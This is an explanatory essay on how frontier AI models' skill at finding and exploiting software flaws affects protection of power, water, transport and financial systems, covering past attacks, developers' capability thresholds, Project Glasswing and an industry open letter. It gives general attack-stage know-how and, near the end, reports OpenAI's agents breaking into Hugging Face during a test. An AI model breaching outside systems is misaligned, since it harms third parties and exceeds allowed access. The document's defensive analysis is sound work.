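# Frontier AI and the security of critical infrastructure: how a capability threshold should change protection urgency

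## How power, water, transport and finance systems are controlled and attacked

Critical infrastructure is the set of services that a society cannot go without for long. The US government counts sixteen sectors, including energy, water, transport and financial services. Computers run nearly all of these services, and private companies own many of them. In 2026, several developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) and some of their partners said the models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to change how urgently operators must protect these systems. Whether they are right depends on the models, on what the computers in a waterworks or a substation do, and on which part of attacking those computers has been hard.

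### From the sensor to the operator's screen

Infrastructure operators use two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles ordinary business such as email, billing, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical processes through equipment such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and railway signals.

A town's water plant uses a control loop to keep the right amount of chlorine in the water. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly runs equipment. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and tells the dosing pump to speed up or slow down, and then the sensor measures again. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US National Institute of Standards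 and Technology's reference on the subject, gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. An operator watches the readings on a screen, called the human-machine interface, and can change the set point there. If the utility also has reservoirs and pumping stations across a district, a central server collects readings from each site every few seconds or every minute and sends commands back. This wider arrangement is called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA).

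An attacker who wants to affect the water can therefore tamper with only a few things: the reading, the PLC's program or set point, the command to the pump, or the operator's screen. Changing the set point alone may achieve little, because the pump has a maximum chlorine output and an operator who sees an odd reading can switch it off. If the attacker also falsifies the screen, the operator won't see the odd reading and so won't know to switch off the pump.

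Electricity grids and railways are controlled in the same way over longer distances. A grid control centre opens and closes breakers in remote substations. A rail control centre polls trains, signals and traction power, and can stop a train before it enters a flooded section. The sectors also depend on one another, and most of all on electricity. Stouffer and colleagues describe how losing one microwave link in a transmission company's control network could take a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and cause a blackout that also stops refineries and water treatment.

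OT is harder to keep secure than IT, mostly because of its design, long service life and maintenance constraints rather than carelessness. Mark Peters, chief executive of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, says in MITRE's *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (2026) that these systems "were built for reliability, not cybersecurity". Office equipment lasts three to five years, and its software updates often install automatically. Plant equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, and may run an operating system that its supplier no longer fixes. Before plant equipment is updated, the supplier and then the plant must test the update, and the owner must schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Often only one vendor can service the equipment, and the owner may lose that vendor's support by installing another firm's security software. Many controllers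 lack the computing power for encryption or event logs, and some have no password protection.

Older plants did have the protection of isolation, since they used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols and had no link to other networks. Companies have since connected them to office networks to get production data and let engineers do maintenance remotely. Stouffer and colleagues regard this loss of isolation as a main reason OT now needs deliberate protection.

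A few terms recur in any account of attacks on these systems. The examples all concern the same imaginary water plant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone can misuse | The plant's remote-access software accepts certain logins without checking the password |
| Exploit | The code or method that misuses the flaw | A short program that sends such a login and gets in |
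| Zero-day | A vulnerability unknown to the supplier, for which no patch exists | An attacker finds the login flaw before the supplier does |
| Patch | The supplier's repair | A new version checks every password, and the plant installs it at the next planned outage |
| Exposed device | A device that anyone can reach directly from the public internet | The PLC at a pumping station answers to a public internet address |
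| Segmentation | Dividing networks so that access to one part does not give access to another | A firewall keeps computers in the billing office from reaching the PLCs |

### Getting in, and then changing the process

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper for the security training organisation SANS, divides an attack designed to cause a particular physical effect into two stages. Much of the argument about AI and infrastructure depends on this division.

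The intrusion stage looks like ordinary espionage. The attacker researches the target, gets into the office network with a deceptive email or a stolen login, sets up a way to return, and explores until they find a route into the control system. The office network itself tends to hold a good deal of information about the plant and its engineering, and a supplier's network may hold the same material. Many intruders stop at this stage. Assante and Lee point out that spying is often more useful to them than breaking anything, and that continued access lets them attack later if they choose.

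In the process stage, the attacker has to learn the plant well enough to change what it does. Ordering a valve to open is easy, but predicting that this will overflow a tank before anyone notices requires knowing the controller's program, the alarm limits, the tank's dimensions and roughly how staff will react. Two plants that make the same product may differ in all of these, so the attacker has to build a tool for that one installation and test it on similar equipment, which may mean buying the hardware. Assante and Lee expect a considerable lag between the stages for this reason. The work also requires expertise in both control engineering and computer intrusion, a combination few groups have had.

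The length of the process stage depends on what the attacker wants. Knocking a control system offline is much easier than causing a chosen kind of damage, and being able to repeat that damage is harder still. Disruption can even happen by accident, since scanning an industrial network for devices may crash its communication cards. Assante and Lee note that an attacker can skip the intrusion stage when the control equipment is itself an exposed device.

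A tool that only speeds up intrusion would help more attackers reach a plant's systems, which is enough for those who want only crude disruption. A tool that also supplied knowledge of how the plant's process works would be a larger change. The best-documented attacks from before AI assistance give some idea of how much effort each stage used to take.

### The Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, traces the intrusion back more than six months. Staff had opened Office documents attached to emails and enabled the small programs inside them, which installed malware. The attackers collected passwords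 and used them to enter the control networks over remote-access connections that seem to have lacked two-factor authentication. The study identified no exploit code in the incident.

The attackers used the intervening months to learn how to operate the three companies' control systems, each of which was different. They also wrote malicious software for the devices that connect control centres to substations, and E-ISAC and SANS judge with high confidence that the attackers tested their tools beforehand. On the day, they took over the operators' workstations, opened the breakers with the companies' own software, and disabled the connecting devices so that nobody could close the breakers remotely. The companies restored power the same day by switching to manual operation. E-ISAC and SANS consider the long reconnaissance the attackers' strongest capability, ahead of their tools and technical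 expertise.

Some details of the attack are uncertain. E-ISAC and SANS say their count of at least 27 substations is probably too low, because one of the companies alone had reported 30. The official account by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, draws on interviews with staff, and the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence. The US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors in a 2021 update.

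The attack of 17 December 2016 had a smaller effect than the 2015 attack, but its method was more worrying. It centred on a single transmission substation and cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, later analysed malware that could send commands to breakers by itself, using the communication protocols of grid equipment. In 2015 people had opened breakers one after another from hijacked screens, whereas this software contained the knowledge needed to do it. One of its two activation dates was 17 December. Dragos said that the attackers had used this malware in Kyiv, and ESET called it highly probable. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated the link only "possibly true", because the grid company had not confirmed finding the malware on its systems. Whether or not it was used in Kyiv, the malware worked, and it suggests that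 attackers can package and reuse part of a specialist's work, although an operator still had to supply the right configuration for each target.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries around 45 per cent of the fuel that the US East Coast uses. On 7 May 2021 an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. The criminal group DarkSide had encrypted part of the company's business IT. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the US Senate a month later that the group had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password.

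No evidence emerged that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut down the pipeline because it could not be sure that the malware would not spread to them. It also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The pipeline restarted on 12 May. By then thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel, partly because drivers had rushed to fill their tanks.

The Colonial Pipeline attack shows that an attacker can stop a physical service without tampering with the equipment that runs it. The operator's response depends on whether it trusts the separation between its office and control networks. A company that can show its control network is separate can choose to keep fuel moving while it rebuilds its office computers, if it can also manage for a while without the business systems that schedule and bill deliveries.

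### The Unitronics controllers, 2023

In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), began taking over PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics, which are common in small water systems. The PLCs it took over were exposed to the internet and had either the factory password or none. CISA's advisory *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated a year later) describes probably four waves of attacks up to January 2024, which compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater. The attackers replaced each controller's program with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the controller could no longer do its job. They also put a political message on the display and locked the owners out of remote repair.

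WaterISAC (2023), the US water sector's information-sharing body, connected the campaign to an intrusion at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa in Pennsylvania, where the affected device helped to regulate water pressure. Staff switched the station to manual operation and the supply continued. In County Mayo, Ireland, about 180 households on a small scheme went without water for two days after an attack with the same message, according to press reports. Few households lost water, but the attackers needed almost no knowledge of the plants, because an empty program stops a pump whatever the pump is for. CISA also warned that the same access could have allowed more serious physical effects, depending on how the owner had set up the device. The group's own claims are unreliable, as several of the attacks it claimed in Israel never took place.

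In Ukraine in 2015, at Colonial and in the Unitronics campaign, the attackers got in with stolen or default passwords. They did not have to discover new software flaws, which is the skill that AI developers now warn about. These cases suggest that a lack of this skill was not what held attackers back. But they are weak evidence about what attackers would do if new flaws became easy to find, because attackers use the easiest way in, and at the time using a password was easier than finding a new flaw.

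### Why finance differs

Banks, exchanges and payment companies own some OT, such as data-centre cooling and door locks, but their product is records of balances, payments and trades. An attacker can do damage by altering or blocking those records, without manipulating physical equipment. Knowing how the institution handles them still helps. The thieves who took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 had been inside its network for about a year and knew how its staff sent payment orders.

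Financial systems are also usually faster to repair. Most are IT, which has a shorter replacement cycle than industrial control equipment, and a bank can restart a server overnight, faster than a water company can restart a treatment works. Many banks have less of this advantage because they still keep their accounts on decades-old core systems that their engineers are reluctant to change.

Financial firms are particularly vulnerable because so many of them depend on the same few suppliers for cloud computing, payment messaging, clearing and trading software. A bank may patch its own machines within days and still have to stop work because a supplier has not patched its systems. In January 2023 ransomware hit ION, a company whose software processes derivatives trades. Banks and brokers in Europe and the United States had to process trades by hand, although the attackers had not broken into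 any of those firms.

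## What it means to say that an AI capability has crossed a threshold

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies and software maintainers early access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software. In a statement issued with the launch, Anthony Grieco said that AI capabilities had "crossed a threshold that fundamentally changes the urgency required to protect critical infrastructure", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Grieco was chief security and trust officer at Cisco, a maker of network equipment and one of the launch partners.

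Grieco was giving a judgement, not reporting a test result, and he was speaking for a partner of the developer. He had first-hand evidence, since Cisco had been running Mythos Preview against its own products, but in a post for Cisco about the launch he calls the findings "illuminating" and gives no figures. He also says there that Cisco is speeding up its work on security products against attackers who use AI. He may still be right, but a company that sells such products gains when customers feel hurried, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

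It is also unclear which infrastructure he had in mind, since the Cisco post refers only to "the infrastructure that powers the internet". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists flaws found in operating systems, web browsers and other common software, while its summary page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, places them "across critical infrastructure". Among the named launch partners, only the bank JPMorganChase operates a service in one of the four sectors discussed here; the rest are technology and security organisations. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing*, a trade journal article, noted that the announcement concerned technology infrastructure broadly, but still judged the consequences for the power sector immediate and serious. A flaw in a common operating system matters to a waterworks, whose office computers and operator screens may run it, but we learn much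 less from it about the PLC that drives the dosing pump.

Anthropic says that AI models can now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious ones. The company expects these abilities to spread soon, with possibly severe consequences for economies and public safety. This is a strong warning, but it is about software, and an operator still has to work out how it applies to a particular plant.

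Other writers use "threshold" as loosely as Grieco did. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* calls the model "a visible capability threshold crossing". In his Cisco post, Grieco also uses the word to mean the minimum skill an attacker needs, which he says AI lowers. These uses are reasonable, but checking whether a model has crossed a threshold requires a defined one, and for that one has to turn to the developers' written policies.

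### The developers' formal thresholds

In those policies, a capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says the risks, or the safeguards it requires of itself, change. To set one, a developer usually starts by imagining an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write down who the attacker is, the stages of the attack and how much damage it might do, then look for bottlenecks that a model could ease.

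OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one, called Cyber uplift level 1.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck that limits the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice | Secure the model; put safeguards against misuse in place before outside release; guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use; contribute to better defensive policies and tools |
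| OpenAI, Critical | With suitable tools and no human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems; or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet this level |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Secure the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) to a suitable level; before outside release, have an internal body accept a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

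A hardened target is one whose owner has already closed the easy ways in. The Unitronics controllers attacked in 2023 were not hardened, because they used the factory password or none, and their attackers needed no AI model. OpenAI's definitions therefore describe a change that matters most to owners who have done the basic security work and have been relying on it.

A model can also meet each of OpenAI's levels in more than one way. In December 2025 OpenAI described a High model as one that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". The second ability is close to the work that Assante and Lee place in the process stage, where the attacker has to understand the plant. But a model can reach High on the first alone, so a High rating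 isn't evidence of any knowledge of pumps or breakers. The Critical definition doesn't mention physical processes, although OpenAI lists the hacking of industrial systems among the disasters that a Critical model could lead to.

These levels refer to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. None of the attacks on Ukraine's grid, Colonial Pipeline or small water systems came close to that scale. A model could be rated below High and still make a week-long outage at one water company much more likely, which would matter greatly to the company and its customers.

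OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model might reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, it treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a forthcoming model, Astra. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In September it placed Astra at Critical, its first model at that level, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reported, and began a limited release within days.

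That release shows that a Critical label does not impose a permanent ban. Under the 2025 framework, development may continue once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal group makes a recommendation, company leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI treated one model as High before it was sure the model had reached that level, and "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached". The date of a label therefore shows when a developer's tests and caution led it to act. The ability may have existed earlier, and attackers may not get it until much later.

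Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework on 17 April 2026, ten days after the Glasswing launch. The framework has lower "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe, in biology, chemistry and AI research. It has no such level for cyberattacks, although most of the harm infrastructure operators have suffered has been of that size. For models that reach the cyber threshold, Google DeepMind recommends security meant to withstand insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues that stricter protection against theft by states would probably slow innovation too much, partly because automated defence and "social adaptation" would reduce the effects of a stolen model. Operators of exposed systems would presumably have to do much of that adaptation, but the framework doesn't assign it to anyone.

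Google DeepMind may also weigh what other companies have released. If a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public, it can judge that its own release adds little risk. This is sensible for a developer deciding about one model, but an infrastructure operator faces attackers who may use any available model. The operator's risk can therefore be highest when each developer's contribution looks small. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found the new version of the framework an improvement but still dependent on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

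The most quoted "threshold" of 2026 came with one of Anthropic's models, but it corresponds to no published cyber level. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the other two frameworks, had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability to keep under investigation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April, it decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, explaining that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs. It cited no threshold in the policy. Anthropic has since widened access by other means. In October 2026, it set up three tiers through which security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer blocks.

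A developer can hold back a model without a formal threshold, and can release a model that has crossed the developer's highest threshold. An operator can't tell from either decision what the model would do to a substation.

### What a threshold asks of an operator

When a model crosses a threshold, infrastructure operators take on no legal duty, and every step these policies require falls on the developer. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it listed stricter isolation and access controls, a pause in internal work that didn't meet them, monitoring of the model's actions, testing with governments and safety organisations, and advice to outside testers on their own security. A water company has no part in these steps and may not even be told about the crossing. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk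 to public safety, but says only that it "may" consider telling other organisations.

Governments have begun to set thresholds of their own, and so far these also apply to developers. Executive Order 14409, which the US president signed on 2 June 2026, directs the National Security Agency and CISA to work out in classified settings when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". It then asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order also promotes defensive AI for local utilities and community banks, as The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* describes, but as help, not as a requirement. In May, according to the University of Maryland, the US administration was proposing mandatory vetting before release, which would also have been a duty on AI companies.

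An operator's duties come from its sector's laws and regulators, and they do not change when a developer announces a new capability level. The operator can use the announcement as evidence when deciding what to do sooner, but it also needs a way to measure how much sooner.

### Protection urgency

Protection urgency here means the expected harm that each week of delay in a protective measure adds. It applies to a particular measure at a particular plant, not to cybersecurity in general. For example, the urgency of installing a firewall between a plant's billing office and its pumps is the expected harm added by each week without one.

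The calculation starts from the expected yearly loss:

**expected yearly loss = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success**

A serious attempt is one by someone who intends harm and has some real chance of causing it, which excludes most of the automated scanning that reaches any device on the internet. Loss per success is the average loss from a successful attack, measured in money or another unit such as days without water. If a plant has several points of entry, the operator does the calculation for each and adds the results.

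A protective measure lowers the total. Write E for the expected yearly loss without the measure and F for the loss with it. The measure prevents a loss of E − F per year, and delaying it by t weeks costs:

**cost of delay = (E − F) × t ÷ 52**

The urgency per week is (E − F) ÷ 52. The operator can compare this with the expense and risk of acting faster, such as overtime, an unplanned outage or the chance that a hurried update stops the plant. The formula assumes a steady threat. If attempts are rising from month to month, the last week of a delay is more harmful than the first, so multiplying the weekly figure by the number of weeks understates the harm of a long delay.

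Probably few operators could estimate the first two terms with confidence, but the formula is still useful for working out what a claim about urgency implies. Grieco's sentence implies that E − F has risen a great deal for many measures at once. The evidence published with the launch covers only part of one term, the chance that an attacker who gets in through software flaws will succeed. It includes no count of attempts or measure of losses.

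If the number of attempts doubles by every route and nothing else changes, each measure prevents twice as much loss, so protection becomes more urgent but the order of work stays the same. If success becomes likelier by only one route, the measures that block that route move up in priority. The starting chance of success also matters, because urgency depends on the absolute increase in expected loss. A tenfold rise in a tiny chance may add less expected loss than a modest rise in a chance that was already large. A measure that wouldn't have stopped the attack has no urgency, however capable the attackers become.

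### Which terms a new capability can change

Most warnings concern the number of attackers who can make a serious attempt. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, writes that abilities which used to need a nation state's resources can now be "placed in far more hands". The Cipher Brief makes much the same point but concedes that outside experts saw no wholly new kind of threat in the models. Not every capable attacker chooses to attack, and some states have been able to disrupt foreign infrastructure for years but have mostly refrained, for reasons that a better model doesn't remove. Criminals who want money may have more use for the new skill. Newcomers may also be less competent than experienced attackers, in which case attempts rise while the average chance of success falls, and the danger to a plant depends on the number of attempts multiplied by that chance. This rise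 can't happen until attackers have such a model, so a developer that withholds one also delays the rise.

Skill at exploiting software bears most directly on an attack's chance of success. How much AI can raise that chance depends on how high it already was. An intruder was already nearly certain to get into a controller with a default password, so AI can add little. The chance of getting into a well-kept network, where the attacker would need a new flaw, may have been very small and could grow many times over. For an attack meant to cause a chosen physical effect, the chance of success is roughly the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of then changing the process as intended. Help with the intrusion alone therefore adds little while the chance of changing the process as intended is close to zero. For crude disruption, only the chance of getting in matters.

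Defenders can use the same models, which lowers attackers' chance of success. By June 2026 the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But a fix protects a plant only once it is installed, which may take a long time for a control system.

The time from disclosure to exploit affects the same term. Suppose attackers have a working exploit x days after a supplier announces a flaw, and the owner installs the patch after y days. The system is open to attack for y − x days, or not at all if the patch comes first. When AI cuts x to almost nothing, that window grows by at most the old value of x. If attackers used to need a month, an office that patches within two weeks goes from no exposure to two weeks of it, and a plant that waits a year for its maintenance outage goes from eleven months to twelve. The plant gains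 more days of exposure, but the change is proportionally small because it was already open to attack for most of the year, whereas the office used to be protected. A larger number of disclosed flaws, each with its own window, could hurt the plant more. Zero-days are a separate problem because the window opens before a patch exists.

In Power Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, contrasts exploitation within 15 minutes with recovery that takes months. Both figures are rough, and his company supplies this industry. They also belong to different terms of the formula, because exploitation time affects the chance that an attack succeeds, while recovery time is part of the harm a successful attack does. That harm depends on the plant's spare parts, backups and staff, however the attacker got in.

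The plant's equipment limits the physical damage an attack can do, and an AI model doesn't change that limit. If the dosing pump in the water plant can't deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine, even a very capable attacker can't make it do so. But a model might help attackers get closer to the limit. The people who emptied the Unitronics controllers used only a small part of what their access allowed, and a model that explained the physical process to them could have raised the average loss per successful attack. Losses could also rise if one flaw in a widely used product let attackers strike many plants in the same week, because neighbouring utilities could then no longer lend each other crews and equipment. Banks have less of this protection, since nothing physical limits how many records an intruder can alter. They rely on limits they build themselves, such as caps on payments, reconciliation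 of accounts and backup copies that an intruder can't reach.

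## The case for treating the threshold as an emergency

Grieco's remark about a threshold was one line in a longer argument that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Glasswing partners broadly share. The argument is that the skill with software flaws that Anthropic claimed for the models at launch will spread within months, eventually to people who want to do harm. Because repairs to the software that infrastructure depends on take years, the argument goes, defenders have to start while few people have the skill.

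In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), the Anthropic researchers who tested the model, say they think defenders will eventually gain more from such models than attackers will, because software companies can use them to fix code before shipping it. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Security researchers once worried that fuzzers would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard tool for securing open-source software. If AI follows the same course, most of the extra danger will fall in a transition period. A protective measure would then prevent much more loss if it were ready before the worst months than after them, which is a good reason to treat the threshold as an emergency.

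### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's first examples were old flaws that people had missed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that much video software relies on. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times.

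Both discoveries show that the model can find flaws that experts and their tools miss, but neither flaw is especially dangerous. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not get into it. It was the most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD in about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical, and they expect it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

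The evidence on writing exploits is stronger. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly every success in its formal version relied on the same two flaws. But Mythos Preview still did much better than the older model when the testers removed those two. Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a program and had a working exploit the next morning. If that is typical, many more people could become able to mount a serious attack.

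Anthropic also cited CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model receives a rough description of each flaw and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a later figure of 74 per cent for Opus 4.6, which reduces the gap from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest score the benchmark allows, so the gap could just as easily understate Mythos Preview's lead as overstate it.

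Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It found it harder to judge how much the model had advanced at discovering flaws. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

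Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had a similar experience in November with a batch of 45 reports. Of the 34 he had checked, 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Curl is an unusually hard test, so these results don't show that the model would find little in neglected software.

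Outsiders couldn't check most of the launch claims because Anthropic withheld details of unpatched flaws, which made up over 99 per cent of the total. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let people confirm later that it had them in April. Contractors it hired to review 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. The claim about skill seems well supported for exploiting flaws, but less so for finding them.

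### How soon others will have it

Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. Carlini and colleagues say the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which every leading developer is pursuing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would take "something like six months" to match the leading models at finding bugs. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's controls.

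Other developers did catch up quickly. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version of Mythos Preview in Epoch AI's comparison, though well behind the version the Glasswing partners received. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that the leading US companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind US ones.

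This only partly supports the premise, because a second developer having a similar model doesn't mean that attackers have one. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. A developer can monitor its users and block some requests, but nobody can do this when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The emergency depends mostly on when attackers get a capable model without such controls, and how quickly US companies overtake one another is a poor guide to that date.

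### Glasswing as a head start

Anthropic says the work of defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years". In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the AI safety researcher and xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks gives one reason. He says operators often leave power and water systems without updates for years because the parts have to keep working together and one failure can set off others. This fits the long equipment lifetimes and slow testing that the US standards institute describes. The premise that defence is slow is probably the least disputed of the three. Even the software makers' share of the work is slow. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws it had disclosed.

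However, if repairs take years and attackers catch up within months, defenders can't finish in time even if they start today. That is a reason to choose carefully what to do first, as well as to start early.

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use the time before others caught up. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. The participants were to search their own products and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of misuse but didn't block requests, so defenders could do work that looks much like an attack.

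Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits are for its own product at its own prices, so they presumably cost the company less than $100 million. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

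Giving the model to software makers first is sensible, because one repair to Linux can protect everyone who installs it. But this approach leaves out most operators, who have to wait for the repair and then install it. Goldstein calls Glasswing responsible and necessary but expects that it will initially reach "only a tiny percentage of the world's vulnerable infrastructure".

Anthropic gave up general sales by holding back the model, which is some evidence that it believed its warning but weaker evidence that the warning is true. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, noted that critics often see ominous announcements by AI companies as marketing.

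### The open letter of August 2026

The argument gained much wider backing on 27 August with OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, signed by Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists banks and insurers among the signatories, as well as technology and security companies. The signatories expect attacks that use AI to become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and name hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

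| Group | What the signatories ask of it |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders; fix the most dangerous weaknesses; limit what each user and program can do; where a patch would disrupt an essential service, use another measure that lowers the risk and check that it works |
| Security companies and technology suppliers | Test defences continually against frontier models; help infrastructure operators to install AI tools and verify fixes; work with equipment makers on patches and interim advice; share threat intelligence |
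| Governments | Pay for defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money; widen trusted access to capable models; coordinate response and recovery; impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on help; make AI agents traceable; share tools and credible threat assessments |

The advice is reasonable, and it takes account of plants that can't patch quickly. But the letter contains no commitments, deadlines or specific investments, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out the same day. It proposes measuring progress by how many organisations have protection and how quickly they contain attacks, but sets no target for either. A small water company that accepted all the advice would still not know who would pay for it. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights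 Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports a related doubt among security practitioners, who think the hard part is turning AI tools into working defences, which takes trained staff and sound basic security.

### Companies that sell the remedy

Many of the signatories sell what the letter recommends. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, and the security companies sell tools and services that use them. CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* adds that OpenAI is perhaps the company most directly responsible for the change it warns about. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI published its technical report on the incident the day before the letter, according to TechInformed. The breach supports the letter's warning about what models can do, but it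 also shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, so withholding general release doesn't remove that danger.

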